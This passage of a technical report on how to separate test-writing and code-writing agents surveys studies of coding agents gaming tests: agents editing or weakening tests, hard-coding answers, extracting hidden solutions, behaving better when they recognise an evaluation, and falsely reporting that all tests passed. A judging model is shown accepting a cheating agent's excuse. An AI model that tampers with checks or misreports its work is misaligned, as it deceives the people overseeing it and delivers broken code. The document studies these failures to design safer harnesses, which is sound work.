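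*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how access to the tests affects an agent when a test is wrong. It used bug repairs from SWE-bench Verified and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, with tests that Claude Sonnet 4 had altered to contradict the written task. A "one-off" version changes one expected value, so the shop's test would require a fee of 4 instead of 5 for an order of 20. A "conflicting" version keeps the original check and adds another that requires a different result, so the shop's tests would require both 5 and 4.

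For the bug repairs, the researchers discarded altered tests that passed with the original fix or with no change at all. That left 349 repairs, plus 103 self-contained programming problems, each in both versions. The researchers prompted the eight models to put the specification first, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that followed these instructions would pass none of these tasks. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting ones. The models passed the programming problems less often, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions.

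Zhong and colleagues then repeated the repairs with read-only tests and with hidden tests. Hiding the tests brought passes on the impossible tasks close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks, probably because the tests had supplied details that the bug reports left out. Most of the remaining passes seemed to come from programs general enough to handle unexpected tests.

With read-only tests, ordinary performance recovered and models could no longer pass by editing the tests. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which relied mainly on editing. On the conflicting repairs, test edits accounted for more than 79% of the passes by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 more often wrote code that passed the tests without behaving correctly elsewhere, which read-only access does not prevent. Zhong and colleagues recommend either hiding the tests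 or making them read-only where possible.

The study's "full access" setting already includes an instruction not to edit the tests, so its rates show how badly such an instruction can fail. The results also depended on the wording. On the conflicting programming problems, all four prompts forbade editing the tests, but GPT-5 passed 92% of them with a loose prompt and 1% with the strictest one. The strictest prompt lowered o3's rate from above 85% to 33%. On the conflicting repairs, loosening the prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. A careful instruction is therefore worth writing, but a team cannot assume it will work equally well on every model and task.

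Allowing several submissions, with feedback after each failure, made the problem slightly worse. The average pass rate rose from 80% to 83% on ordinary repairs and from 33% to 38% on conflicting ones. The implementer in a test-and-repair loop gets similar feedback and repeated attempts.

An agent can pass an impossible task with a correct program. In one example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found a test that required two references to the same class to differ, and reversed the check. The edit corrected the test, but the agent had still disobeyed the instruction and removed the evidence that the test and the specification disagreed. When separate agents write the tests and the code, a person would want to see that disagreement, because the tester may have made a mistake.

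Impossible tasks are also artificial. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* argues that they show whether models can exploit a bad specification, which may not predict behaviour on real problems. But it also reports that models interfered with the evaluation and fitted their code to the tests on GSO, a benchmark in which agents try to make code run faster, even though those tasks were possible.

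### Rates on models from 2026

The models in ImpossibleBench are now more than a year old, and newer ones seem to exploit tests less often, though not consistently. *Reward Hacking*, which summarises Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates on a different set of impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview exploited 37.5% of them without a warning in the prompt and 20.0% with one. Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 45.0% without the warning and 37.5% with it. The warning helped the newer model much more, but 20.0% is still too high for a team to rely on an instruction alone.

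In June, the independent evaluator METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could complete ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating attempts. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did.

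More recent reports describe less cheating. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives average cheating rates of about 10% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5 on a benchmark still in development.

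These rates may not carry over to everyday work. In one of peralice's test environments, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line only lowered Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%. If a model behaves better when it recognises that it is being evaluated, a low shortcut rate on a benchmark is a poor reason to give it write access to a real test suite. The result is tentative, since it comes from a few days' work on a single environment.

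Hidden material also has to be inaccessible in practice. Snorkel AI (2026) looked for signs that agents knew they were working on its benchmark of real software tasks, and found them in 49% of Claude Fable 5's attempts and 16.7% of Claude Opus 4.8's. These signs tended to appear alongside attempts to exploit the benchmark, most often by searching for an existing solution. A private project has fewer solutions online, but its hidden tests may remain in an old branch, a build log or a shared cache.

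### What visible tests do to the program

An implementer can leave every test untouched and still produce a program that works only where the tests look. SpecBench, the set of 30 large programming tasks described earlier, measures this as a gap,

Δ = s_visible − s_hidden,

where s_visible and s_hidden are the shares of visible and hidden tests that the program passes. In one task, the agent had to build a database. The visible tests checked selecting, joining, grouping and filtering data separately, and the hidden tests combined them in one query. One agent wrote a separate piece of code for each feature, but the grouping code could not find columns that a join had added. The program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 percentage points.

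The largest gap on any task with a reference solution under 10,000 lines was 21 points, while on tasks over 25,000 lines it reached 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of ways features can interact grows faster than the number of tests for single features. But size is only a rough guide, since the fitted trend for the worst tenth of cases has an R² of 0.21, leaving most of the variation unexplained.

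A harness can widen the gap between visible and hidden test scores by choosing among programs on their visible scores. In one run, the agent wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote the "compiler" that was a table of memorised inputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The harness kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Deliberate exploits like this were rare, and most failures came from features that did not work together or from missed edge cases. Giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap.

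Zhao and colleagues showed the implementer better tests, which combined features, and kept the hidden suite the same. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Better visible tests seem to help when the agent could have built the right thing but had no signal to do so, and to help less when combining the features is too hard for it.

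Every agent in SpecBench had visible tests, so the study cannot show whether seeing them made the programs worse. *Building to the Test* includes runs without visible tests. It had two agents, running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library in a different web framework. The original table served as the specification, and 222 tests operated a small demonstration app to compare the new version's behaviour with the original's.

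In six runs the agents had no access to these tests, and their libraries passed between 148 and 189 of them. In another twelve, the agents could run the tests and see each one's name and result, but not its code. Agents ran the tests in eleven of those twelve runs, and each of the eleven ended with 221 or 222 passes. But in seven of the eleven, the agent had put at least one main feature, such as sorting or row selection, directly into the demonstration app, and the library's own version was unused or missing. One GPT run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

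The researchers confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. After they replaced one GPT library's column-resizing code with code that did nothing, all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they made the same change to a Claude library that the app did use, 12 of the 29 failed.

The agents could not read the tests, so hiding the test code is not enough when the tests check the wrong object. The harness could have supplied the demonstration app and connected it to the library, as the researchers did to score the six runs whose agents had no test access and had not built an app. Likewise, the tester should call the function or library that the specification names, and the implementer should not control any program in between.

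Access to the tests also stopped Claude from writing its own. It wrote 10 or 11 test files in each of the three runs without access and none in the six runs with it. Still, the runs without access missed 33 to 74 behaviours each, so withholding all feedback had a serious drawback too. The prompt made some difference for Claude, which kept every feature in the library when told to treat the tests as a development aid. GPT moved features into the app in all five runs in which it used the tests, whichever prompt it had. With only three runs per model and condition, these proportions are rough.

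### Small tasks with little or no gap

Hidden tests don't always reveal a problem. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents three-step tasks in small web services whose main files had 57 to 123 lines. When the project had no rules file, the final programs passed 98.2% of the hidden tests. Sion and April's 15 small services, built from precise specifications, passed all of their hidden tests.

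The agents in Dhuri's study ran as a low-privilege user who could not open the hidden tests or the reference solutions. A search of 807 step records for the protected file paths found six matches, none of which was a real attempt to read the files. Three involved a test that the agent had given a similar name. In the other three, the agent had listed the running processes, which revealed parts of the experiment's set-up but not the tests. This is encouraging, but agents that can solve nearly every task honestly have little to gain by looking for the answers. The study also provides little evidence about tampering, because the agents never had access to the tests that counted.

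Dhuri mainly asked whether a page of written rules controls an agent. The study placed a technical gate in front of some services that agents were not supposed to use. With the gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked every request. In 7 of 45 comparable runs without the gate, a forbidden request reached the service. These boundaries did not involve tests, but the case for enforcing read-only access is the same, because a rare violation is harmless if the harness blocks it.

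The rules file told agents to do exactly what the task asked, but also to add idempotency keys, which let a service recognise a repeated request. Codex CLI added keys where the task had not asked for them, which lowered its score on the hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. In 11 of its 36 steps, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, although the program failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests did pass, because they were based on the same interpretation of the instructions as the code.

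The hidden tests exposed this conflict because Dhuri wrote them from the task text and followed the task where the two rules clashed. A tester that followed the other rule would have required the keys too, and the program would have passed even with the tests hidden from the implementer.

Hidden tests can also add little when something else already catches the problem. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) set up LiveCodeBench problems so that agents could easily hard-code answers or edit the test files. A model judging the agents' work detected clear cases well, and held-out tests improved detection only minimally. These were short programs, where a reviewer can often see a hard-coded answer. In a database with many thousands of lines of code, it is much harder to spot by reading that features work only when used separately.

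### Training with tests the agent cannot see

Hidden tests may also affect how an agent writes its own tests, if developers use them in training. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained the open model Kimi K2.7 Code by reinforcement learning on 1,700 tasks. The model saw each specification but never the checks that graded the new behaviour. For the 1,000 tasks in existing code projects, the reward was

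R = 1[all existing-behaviour tests pass] × (F₁ + … + Fₙ)/n.

The first factor is 1 if the program breaks none of the tests for existing behaviour and 0 otherwise. Each F corresponds to one of the n hidden checks of the new behaviour, and is 1 if the program passes that check and 0 if it fails. A program that passes 3 of 12 new checks and breaks nothing scores 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks one existing behaviour scores 0.

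After training, the model solved 64.8% of SWE-bench Pro, up from 60.1%, and its score rose on five other benchmarks. The researchers then compared how the original and trained models had worked on tasks that only the trained model solved. One task required default parameter values in both named and unnamed functions. The original model's code handled only unnamed functions, and every test it wrote used one. The trained model first tried the named example in the specification, then several other forms.

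In another task, the original model wrongly treated a two-dimensional physics problem as one-dimensional. It checked its program against reference data based on the same assumption, so the check passed. The trained model first chose a two-dimensional solution, then worked out the input that should produce it, and used the pair as a test. The test exposed an instability that the model could fix before submitting.

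Mehta and colleagues attribute the change to hiding the checks. If the model cannot see the checks that determine its reward, tests based on the requirement are its best guide. This is plausible, but they trained no comparison model with visible checks, so the effect of hiding them remains unmeasured. The examples also come only from tasks that the trained model newly solved, so its habits may be worse on average than they suggest. At most, the study suggests that an agent trained this way could test its own work better. It does not show that hiding tests during a single job teaches the agent anything.

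### Choosing what the implementer may see

Read-only tests are a sensible default. They take almost no effort to set up, give the implementer examples to work from, and remove the simplest way to fake a pass. They are probably enough for a small change that a person will read. The implementer should also be told not to edit the tests, so that it doesn't waste attempts trying. Full access makes sense mainly for a prototype, or while someone is still repairing the test suite.

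A team should add hidden tests when the program is large, when the implementer will get many attempts, or when nobody will read the code. Hiding the whole suite works best if the specification gives the names, formats and error types that the tests rely on. Otherwise the implementer may fail tests over details it couldn't have known, which could explain part of the loss on ordinary tasks in ImpossibleBench.

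For most substantial work, it is best to split the test suite so that the implementer can read some tests and the harness holds back the rest. Every rule in the specification should have tests in both parts. For the shop, an order of exactly 50 could be visible and an order of 50.01 held out, with a few ordinary orders in each part. Some tests that combine features should also be visible, since they helped on SpecBench's database task. The held-out tests must check only what the specification requires.

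If the visible and held-out tests are about equally hard, a large gap between their pass rates suggests that the implementer has fitted the code to the visible tests. The team can make the two sets similar in difficulty by grouping the tests by rule and difficulty, then splitting each group at random. With only ten held-out tests, each failure changes the pass rate by ten percentage points, so someone should look at the failures before drawing conclusions. A held-out test loses some value once the implementer revises the code in response to its result. The team should therefore keep a few tests for a single run at the end and never use their results to choose among versions.

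A person should check the tests' expected results against the specification before making the tests read-only or hiding them. Access limits prevent tampering and reduce overfitting, but they cannot correct a misreading of the specification that both agents share. Hiding a test also removes one chance to catch the mistake, because an implementer that could read the test might notice that it contradicts the specification. The reviewer should therefore check hidden tests at least as carefully as visible ones.

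## Deciding whether the test or the code is wrong

An agent that writes both the program and its tests can resolve a failure by editing whichever one looks wrong. When separate agents write them and neither can edit the other's work, the harness needs a rule for what to do when a test fails, such as when the shop's function returns 0 for an order of exactly 50 and the test expects 5. In AgentCoder, the implementer always changes the code, which works well only if most failures come from wrong code.

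### What a failing test means

Suppose that 20% of an implementer's programs are wrong. The tests catch 70% of the wrong programs but also fail 10% of the correct ones. Now suppose that a better implementer gets only 5% of its programs wrong, while the tests stay the same. For every 1,000 programs, the results are:

| | 20% of programs wrong | 5% of programs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that fail | 140 of 200 | 35 of 50 |
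| Correct programs that fail | 80 of 800 | 95 of 950 |
| Chance that a failure means wrong code | 140/220 = 64% | 35/130 = 27% |

In general, if p is the share of programs that are wrong, d the fault detection rate and f the share of correct programs that fail, then

P(wrong code | failure) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

With the better implementer, nearly three quarters of the failures are false alarms. For 64% of failures to come from wrong code again, the tests would have to fail only about 2% of correct programs instead of 10%. So as implementers improve, false alarms become the main problem unless the tests improve at the same pace. Most of the programs sent back for repair under AgentCoder's rule would then be correct, which is the kind of damage that invalid frozen tests did in ExecCritic. A release gate that used the same tests would block those correct programs.

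The 10% applies to the whole suite, so it tends to rise as the tester adds tests. If each of ten tests has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a correct program fails at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) found that 623 of 14,320 generated tests, or 4.4%, had expected results that didn't match the reference program's behavior.

When a test is wrong, the mistake is usually in the expected output. In *Nexus* (2025), GPT-4.1-nano wrote tests for seven benchmarks. On each benchmark, about 80% or more of the wrong tests had an incorrect expected output, and any others had a bad input.

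### What to send back to the implementer

After a failure, the harness can give the implementer almost no information or show it the whole test. More detail generally makes the code easier to repair, but also easier to fit to the test.

| What the harness returns | How it helps with repair | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Shows that work remains | Very little per attempt |
| Names of the failing tests | May point to a feature | The input, if the name describes it |
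| A counterexample | Lets the implementer reproduce the failure and check the rule | One input and, through the rule, its expected result |
| The full log | Can show where the program went wrong | Often some lines of the test |
| The test itself | Lets the implementer rerun the test and look for mistakes in it | Every input and expected result |

A counterexample for the shop could look like this:

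```text
input:     shipping_fee(50)
observed:  0
violates:  R2 (if the total is from 0 to 50, the fee is 5)
```

Even minimal test feedback can help an agent. In *BackendForge*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 56 web services from written specifications. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed two of them without feedback. It completed seven when it could run the hidden tests and was told only whether it had passed or which stage had failed (the build, the start-up or the tests). In one run, it gave up after nine failures although it had attempts left.

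*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache et al., 2026) compared a bare message with test output on 394 faulty Python programs. GPT-4o repaired 57.5% of the programs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5% when told only "The code is wrong. Please fix it". With the test output, they repaired 60.4% and 66.6%. For GPT-4o, the whole gain came from tasks based on real projects, where the rate rose from 35.7% to 42.1%. A smaller experiment in Java found no significant difference. Both models are old, and the bare message was always true because every program was faulty. When many failures are false alarms, an implementer that receives only "fail" has no way to tell whether the test is wrong.

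Test names add little unless they describe the test. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) treats output as unhelpful for locating a fault if it shows only test names and not the source files involved. A name such as `test_order_of_exactly_50` is more useful, but it also reveals the test's input.

A written diagnosis can help a model fix a program more than an input that breaks it. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge solutions to programming contest problems. When it rejects a solution, the model gives a verdict, a diagnosis and usually a short script that generates a failing input. Two other models then used different combinations of these to revise their programs. The table shows average scores on the 12 hardest problems, based on the best of up to eight submissions.

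| Feedback | Qwen3.6-35B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Official verdict and partial score | 17.4 | 35.5 |
| Model's verdict and script | 13.4 | 35.8 |
| Model's verdict and diagnosis | 20.1 | 39.1 |
| All three from the model | 19.3 | 38.3 |

The script contained neither the observed result nor the violated rule, so the comparison doesn't show how well a full counterexample would work. Failing inputs also helped check the diagnoses. When programmers reviewed 400 diagnoses, the generated input broke the program in 71.6% of cases where the diagnosis was correct and 10.3% of cases where it was wrong or empty. Confirming that an input broke the program required a reference solution. Without one, a harness can confirm only that the program returns what the tester reported.

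A poor diagnosis can be worse than none. In Lalonde and colleagues' experiment, comments that the small model GPT-4o-mini wrote in the style of an expert produced lower repair rates than the bare message, 50.2% for GPT-4o and 56.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A log can help when the fault lies deep in the program. In one of Tao and colleagues' repairs, a trace of repeated function calls exposed one wrong choice in an otherwise plausible patch. The harness can shorten the output to limit what the implementer learns. On one benchmark, *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) returned at most two wrong answers, from the shortest cases, each with its input, actual output and expected output. It capped the feedback at 2,000 characters and kept half of the tests private.

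No form of feedback can help with a fault that the tests miss. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of programs that passed all the visible tests failed hidden ones, depending on the method. In one set of 55 cases, every first program passed the visible tests, so the repair loop changed nothing, even though five programs failed the hidden tests.

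### Written feedback in the finite-element study

Hamdi and colleagues sent the implementer only written feedback and the names of the failing tests, so the implementer could learn an expected result only if the tester included it in the message. This arrangement had the study's highest consistency scores, but the researchers didn't try it with any other form of feedback, so the study cannot show how much the written feedback contributed.

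The tester also had the final say in every dispute, and it approved 16 wrong programs in total across the two ways of assigning the roles. Fifteen of them came from two tasks. Eight were for a function that describes the shape of a triangular plate element, and seven were for a plate-bending program that the implementer had to write without ready-made helper functions. On the plate-bending task, Astra approved five wrong programs from Fable, although it had solved the task itself in three of five one-shot attempts. In a separate experiment, each model's tests for the triangular-element task had accepted the reference solution and rejected the prepared faulty programs every time. The tester's approval was therefore least reliable on the hardest tasks, and a tester that did well on prepared faults could still miss the implementer's real ones.

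### Whether the tests may change

Tests are usually frozen because an agent under pressure to pass them may weaken them. Hamdi and colleagues found that in 30 of the 249 incorrect programs from agents that had checked their own work, the agent had changed the test, or its interpretation of the result, to fit the wrong code. For example, Kimi K3 replaced the correct expected value for a stress with a calculation that matched its own incorrect output. A tester that never sees the code may also weaken its tests. Liang and colleagues describe a "self-repair trap", in which repeated repairs can favour assertions that are easier to pass.

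Yu and colleagues argue against freezing the tests, because the agent would then keep working towards its own early mistakes. In their method, TDD-Agent, one agent revises its tests along with its code. To test this, they compared several versions of the method on 455 missing functions, and the table shows the percentage that each version completed correctly.

| Version | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
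|---|---|---|---|
| No tests, no revision | 68.35 | 73.63 | 52.97 |
| No tests, agent reviews and revises its code | 72.09 | 81.53 | 54.06 |
| Tests frozen, agent revises its code | 70.11 | 79.56 | 57.36 |
| Agent revises both | 78.24 | 90.77 | 59.34 |

Revising both the tests and the code raised the score by 2 to 11 percentage points over freezing the tests. With two of the three models, freezing the tests did slightly worse than having the agent review its own code without tests. Over successive rounds, the revised tests also became more accurate, ran more of the code and caught more seeded faults. The agent sometimes broke correct code to satisfy a wrong test, or dropped a valid test to accommodate wrong code, but these cases made up less than 10% of the failures.

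This is good evidence against freezing the first version of the tests unchecked, since nothing had filtered out the wrong ones, but it is weaker evidence against freezing in general. Whenever the tests passed, the agent received a prompt suggesting that it strengthen or extend them, which it could not do when the tests were frozen. So some of the gain may have come from new tests, which a team can allow while keeping the existing ones frozen. The experiment also had no separate tester, and revising the tests and the code together left many mistakes that both shared.

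A reasonable compromise is to let only the tester change a frozen test, with stricter rules for changes to expected behaviour. Liang and colleagues recommend recording whether a repair affects the syntax, the setup, the inputs or the expected behaviour. The tester could fix a wrong import freely, but changing an expected fee from 5 to 0 would require a rule in the specification supporting the new value.

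Another model can compare the old and new versions of a test to see whether the change weakened it. In *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 checked tests that a model had updated after a code change, and it agreed with people on 375 of 382 sampled cases. But only seven of those 375 were weakened tests. A judge that approved every change would have agreed with people almost as often, so the result is little evidence of how many weakened tests the model would catch.

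### Who decides

#### The specification

The easiest way to settle a dispute over a failed test is to require the tester to cite the sentence that supports the expected result. Guo and colleagues used this rule while building their benchmark. One agent proposed tests and cited the specification or the interface description for each. If the trial program failed a test, a second agent checked the test against the same two documents. If it accepted the test, a third agent could repair the program but not the test.

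The reviewing agent rejected 113 tests, and 640 made it into the benchmark. The most common reasons for rejection included reading too much into the task and asserting something the documents did not support. For example, when a user tries to delete an item that doesn't exist, one service may report an error and another success. If the specification doesn't define the result, a test that requires either one adds a requirement.

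This rule works best against invented requirements. It works less well against misreadings, because a tester that takes "over 50" to include 50 can cite the correct sentence to support the wrong fee.

#### A third agent

A third agent can judge whether the test or the code is wrong, but it will reject some valid tests. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025) showed a model 449 official tests with their output and asked whether each test failed for the reason in the bug report. The model wrongly answered no for 128 of them, or 29%.

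Such a referee could still be useful when most failures are false alarms. Suppose it rejects 29% of the valid failures and an assumed 80% of the false alarms. Of the 130 failures from the better implementer, about 25 of the 35 valid ones and 19 of the 95 false alarms would remain. The code would then be wrong in 57% of the remaining failures, up from 27%, but the team would lose ten valid failures.

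The referee should see the specification, the input and the two results, but not the implementer's argument. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 look for cheating in records of agents working on impossible bug repairs, and it caught only 57% to 65% of the cases. One task was to stop using outdated names for two database settings, but a faulty test gave the old name priority. The implementer followed the test and called this backward compatibility, and Opus 4 accepted the explanation.

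#### A person

People also find wrong tests hard to spot. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) asked 86 Python programmers whether assertions correctly described what a function returns. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with about the same confidence. Written explanations didn't help overall, and poor ones made people more confident than no explanation did.

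One of the paper's examples is an assertion about the function in AgentCoder's printed example, which reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The assertion ignores pairs of equal numbers, so it would reject a correct program when the only close pair is two identical numbers. General assertions like this are probably harder to judge than a single expected value, so a person settling a dispute should get a concrete question, such as "What is the fee for an order of exactly 50?", without being told which agent gave which answer.

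The answer should go into the specification. Otherwise, the next run can repeat the same plausible mistake, as *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) points out. In the system that paper describes, each counterexample that an expert accepts leads to a reviewed change in the governing document, and the system can reuse the counterexample to test later versions.

### Letting the implementer stop

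The implementer also needs a way to report a bad test without having to pass it. In their main experiment, Zhong and colleagues prompted agents to stop and explain if a test was wrong, but the harness kept returning failures and prompting for another attempt. In a variation, an agent could end the run immediately by submitting "flag_for_human_intervention".

On the bug repairs with contradictory tests, this option lowered GPT-5's rate of passing by breaking the specification from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. It helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1, for which read-only tests are probably a better safeguard. The option slightly lowered performance on ordinary tasks, but that drop was small compared with the improvement in the OpenAI models.

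If the harness returns a counterexample, the implementer can object that R2 does not apply, but if it returns only "fail", the implementer has nothing specific to dispute. When the implementer flags a test as wrong, the flag should start a review without cancelling the test. Otherwise the implementer could use flags to avoid difficult work.

These measures could be combined as follows, although none of the studies tested the whole sequence:

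1. The harness reruns the failing test on the unchanged program. If the result varies or the setup is broken, the test goes back to the tester.
2. Otherwise, the implementer receives a counterexample with the rule it violates. It can revise the program or flag the test and cite a rule in its defence.
3. If it flags the test, a referee that has seen neither the code nor the agents' arguments compares both results with the specification.
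4. If the specification does not settle the matter, a person answers the question and adds the answer to the specification.
5. If the test was wrong, the tester corrects it, and the harness restores the last version of the program from before the implementer tried to satisfy it. The harness then runs the full suite again.

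## How often two agents on one model make the same mistake

If the implementer and the tester misread a requirement in the same way, the faulty program passes the test and nobody investigates. Long before coding agents existed, engineers studied how often separate teams make the same mistake, because of a technique called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority's answer. The more often the versions fail together, the less this improves reliability.

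### Why separate readers share misreadings

Suppose two agents each misread 5.9% of the requirements in a specification. If their mistakes were independent, both would misread the same requirement 0.35% of the time (0.059²). *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows that multiplying the rates usually gives too low a figure, even if the programmers never communicate. Its model covers programs that fail on inputs, but the same algebra applies to agents that misread requirements.

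Let t be the chance that an agent misreads a particular requirement. Two agents working separately both misread it with probability t². The average over all requirements is

E[t²] = E[t]² + Var(t).

Independence predicts a rate of E[t]², and the variance, Var(t), measures how much t differs between requirements. A variance cannot be negative, so separate agents share at least as many misreadings as independence predicts. The two rates are equal only if every requirement is equally easy to misread.

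Take a specification with 90 clear requirements and 10 difficult ones:

| Requirements | Chance of misreading each | Expected number one agent misreads | Expected number both misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 clear | 1% | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 10 difficult | 50% | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| All 100 | 5.9% on average | 5.9 | about 2.5 |

Both agents misread 2.5% of the requirements, about seven times the 0.35% that independence predicts. Nearly all of these are difficult ones.

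*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the probability that the second author fails where the first has failed as E[t] + Var(t)/E[t], which is 42.5% here. So the tester misreads 5.9% of requirements overall, but 42.5% of those the implementer misread. It reads the other 57.5% of those correctly, so it is still useful.

Two runs of one model with the same prompt fit this theory rather well, because they are separate draws from the same distribution. But a model may misread a phrase the same way every time, which makes t equal to 1 for that requirement. If every t were either 0 or 1, then t² would equal t, and the second agent would share all of the first one's misreadings. With an average of 5.9%, the joint rate can therefore be anywhere from 0.35% to 5.9%, so a team can't work out how often two copies of a model will make the same mistake from the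 model's average error rate alone.

Adding more agents and taking a majority vote can make errors more likely. Eckhardt and Lee showed that this happens on inputs where more than half of the possible authors fail. If 60% of possible authors fail on an input, a majority of three agents is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of five is wrong 68% of the time.

### Two different kinds of author

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to authors who work by different methods. Each kind of author has its own chance of misreading a requirement, t_A or t_B, and the average chance that both misread it is

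E[t_A t_B] = E[t_A]E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B).

The covariance measures whether the same requirements are difficult for both. It can be negative, so, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out, a pair need no longer do worse than independence predicts. Suppose each kind of agent finds 10 of the 100 requirements difficult, with the same chances as before:

| Difficult requirements in common | Both agents misread |
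|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 1.3% |
| 0 | 0.11% |

If the two agents find different requirements difficult, they make the same mistake less often than the 0.35% expected if their mistakes were independent. An implementer and a tester on one model also differ a little because they have different instructions. The theory cannot predict whether that changes which requirements they find difficult.

### Misreading in the same way

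When both agents misread a requirement, the bug stays hidden only if they misread it in the same way. Suppose a late fee applies 30 days after delivery, but the implementer counts from the invoice date and the tester from the order date. Both are wrong, but a test in which the invoice and order dates differ will usually fail and expose the problem. Eckhardt and Lee count different wrong outputs on the same input as a joint failure because neither contributes a right answer to a majority vote. In testing, though, the difference is useful because it makes the test fail.

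If the possible misreadings have probabilities r₁, r₂ and so on, the chance that both agents choose the same one is r₁² + r₂² + …. For a difficult requirement with two misreadings of 25% each, this is 12.5%, half of the 25% chance that both agents are wrong. If every requirement in the example had two equally likely misreadings, the share of hidden misreadings would fall from 2.5% to about 1.25%. But some phrases, such as the shop's "over 50", have only one likely misreading, so two agents that both misunderstand the phrase will almost certainly agree on the wrong fee.

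Comparing several testers' answers before freezing the tests exposes requirements the model reads inconsistently, but seldom those it consistently misreads. Suppose a requirement has one likely misreading, and t is the chance that a tester adopts it. If t is 0.5, five answers all agree only about 6% of the time, so the team nearly always sees the disagreement. If t is 0.95, all five are wrong 77% of the time, and the team sees only agreement.

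### Programs by students and by agents

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification. The program had to check 15 conditions, most of them geometric, on a set of radar points and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared 241 true-or-false results per input with those of a trusted program.

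Suppose the versions fail independently, and let pᵢ be the failure rate of version i. The chance that no version fails on an input is P₀ = ∏(1 − pᵢ), and the chance that exactly one fails is P₁ = Σ pᵢ ∏_{j≠i}(1 − pⱼ). Over 1,000,000 inputs, the expected number on which at least two versions fail is 1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁). Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives an expected count of 127 for the students' programs, compared with an actual count of 1,255.

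About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and students at both universities made the same mistakes. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student considered an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

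*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the experiment with agents. Twenty-three models, running in five agent tools, each wrote one program in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests and were then run on the million inputs.

| | Students | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs on the million inputs | 27 | 48 |
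| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number that independence predicts | 127 | 115 |

The agents' programs were better on average, but they still failed together almost four times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs got the same two conditions wrong. Both conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so a program should find the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead found the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 2, but the circle through all three has a radius of 2.5. If the given radius were 2.2, these programs would wrongly report that the points do not fit.

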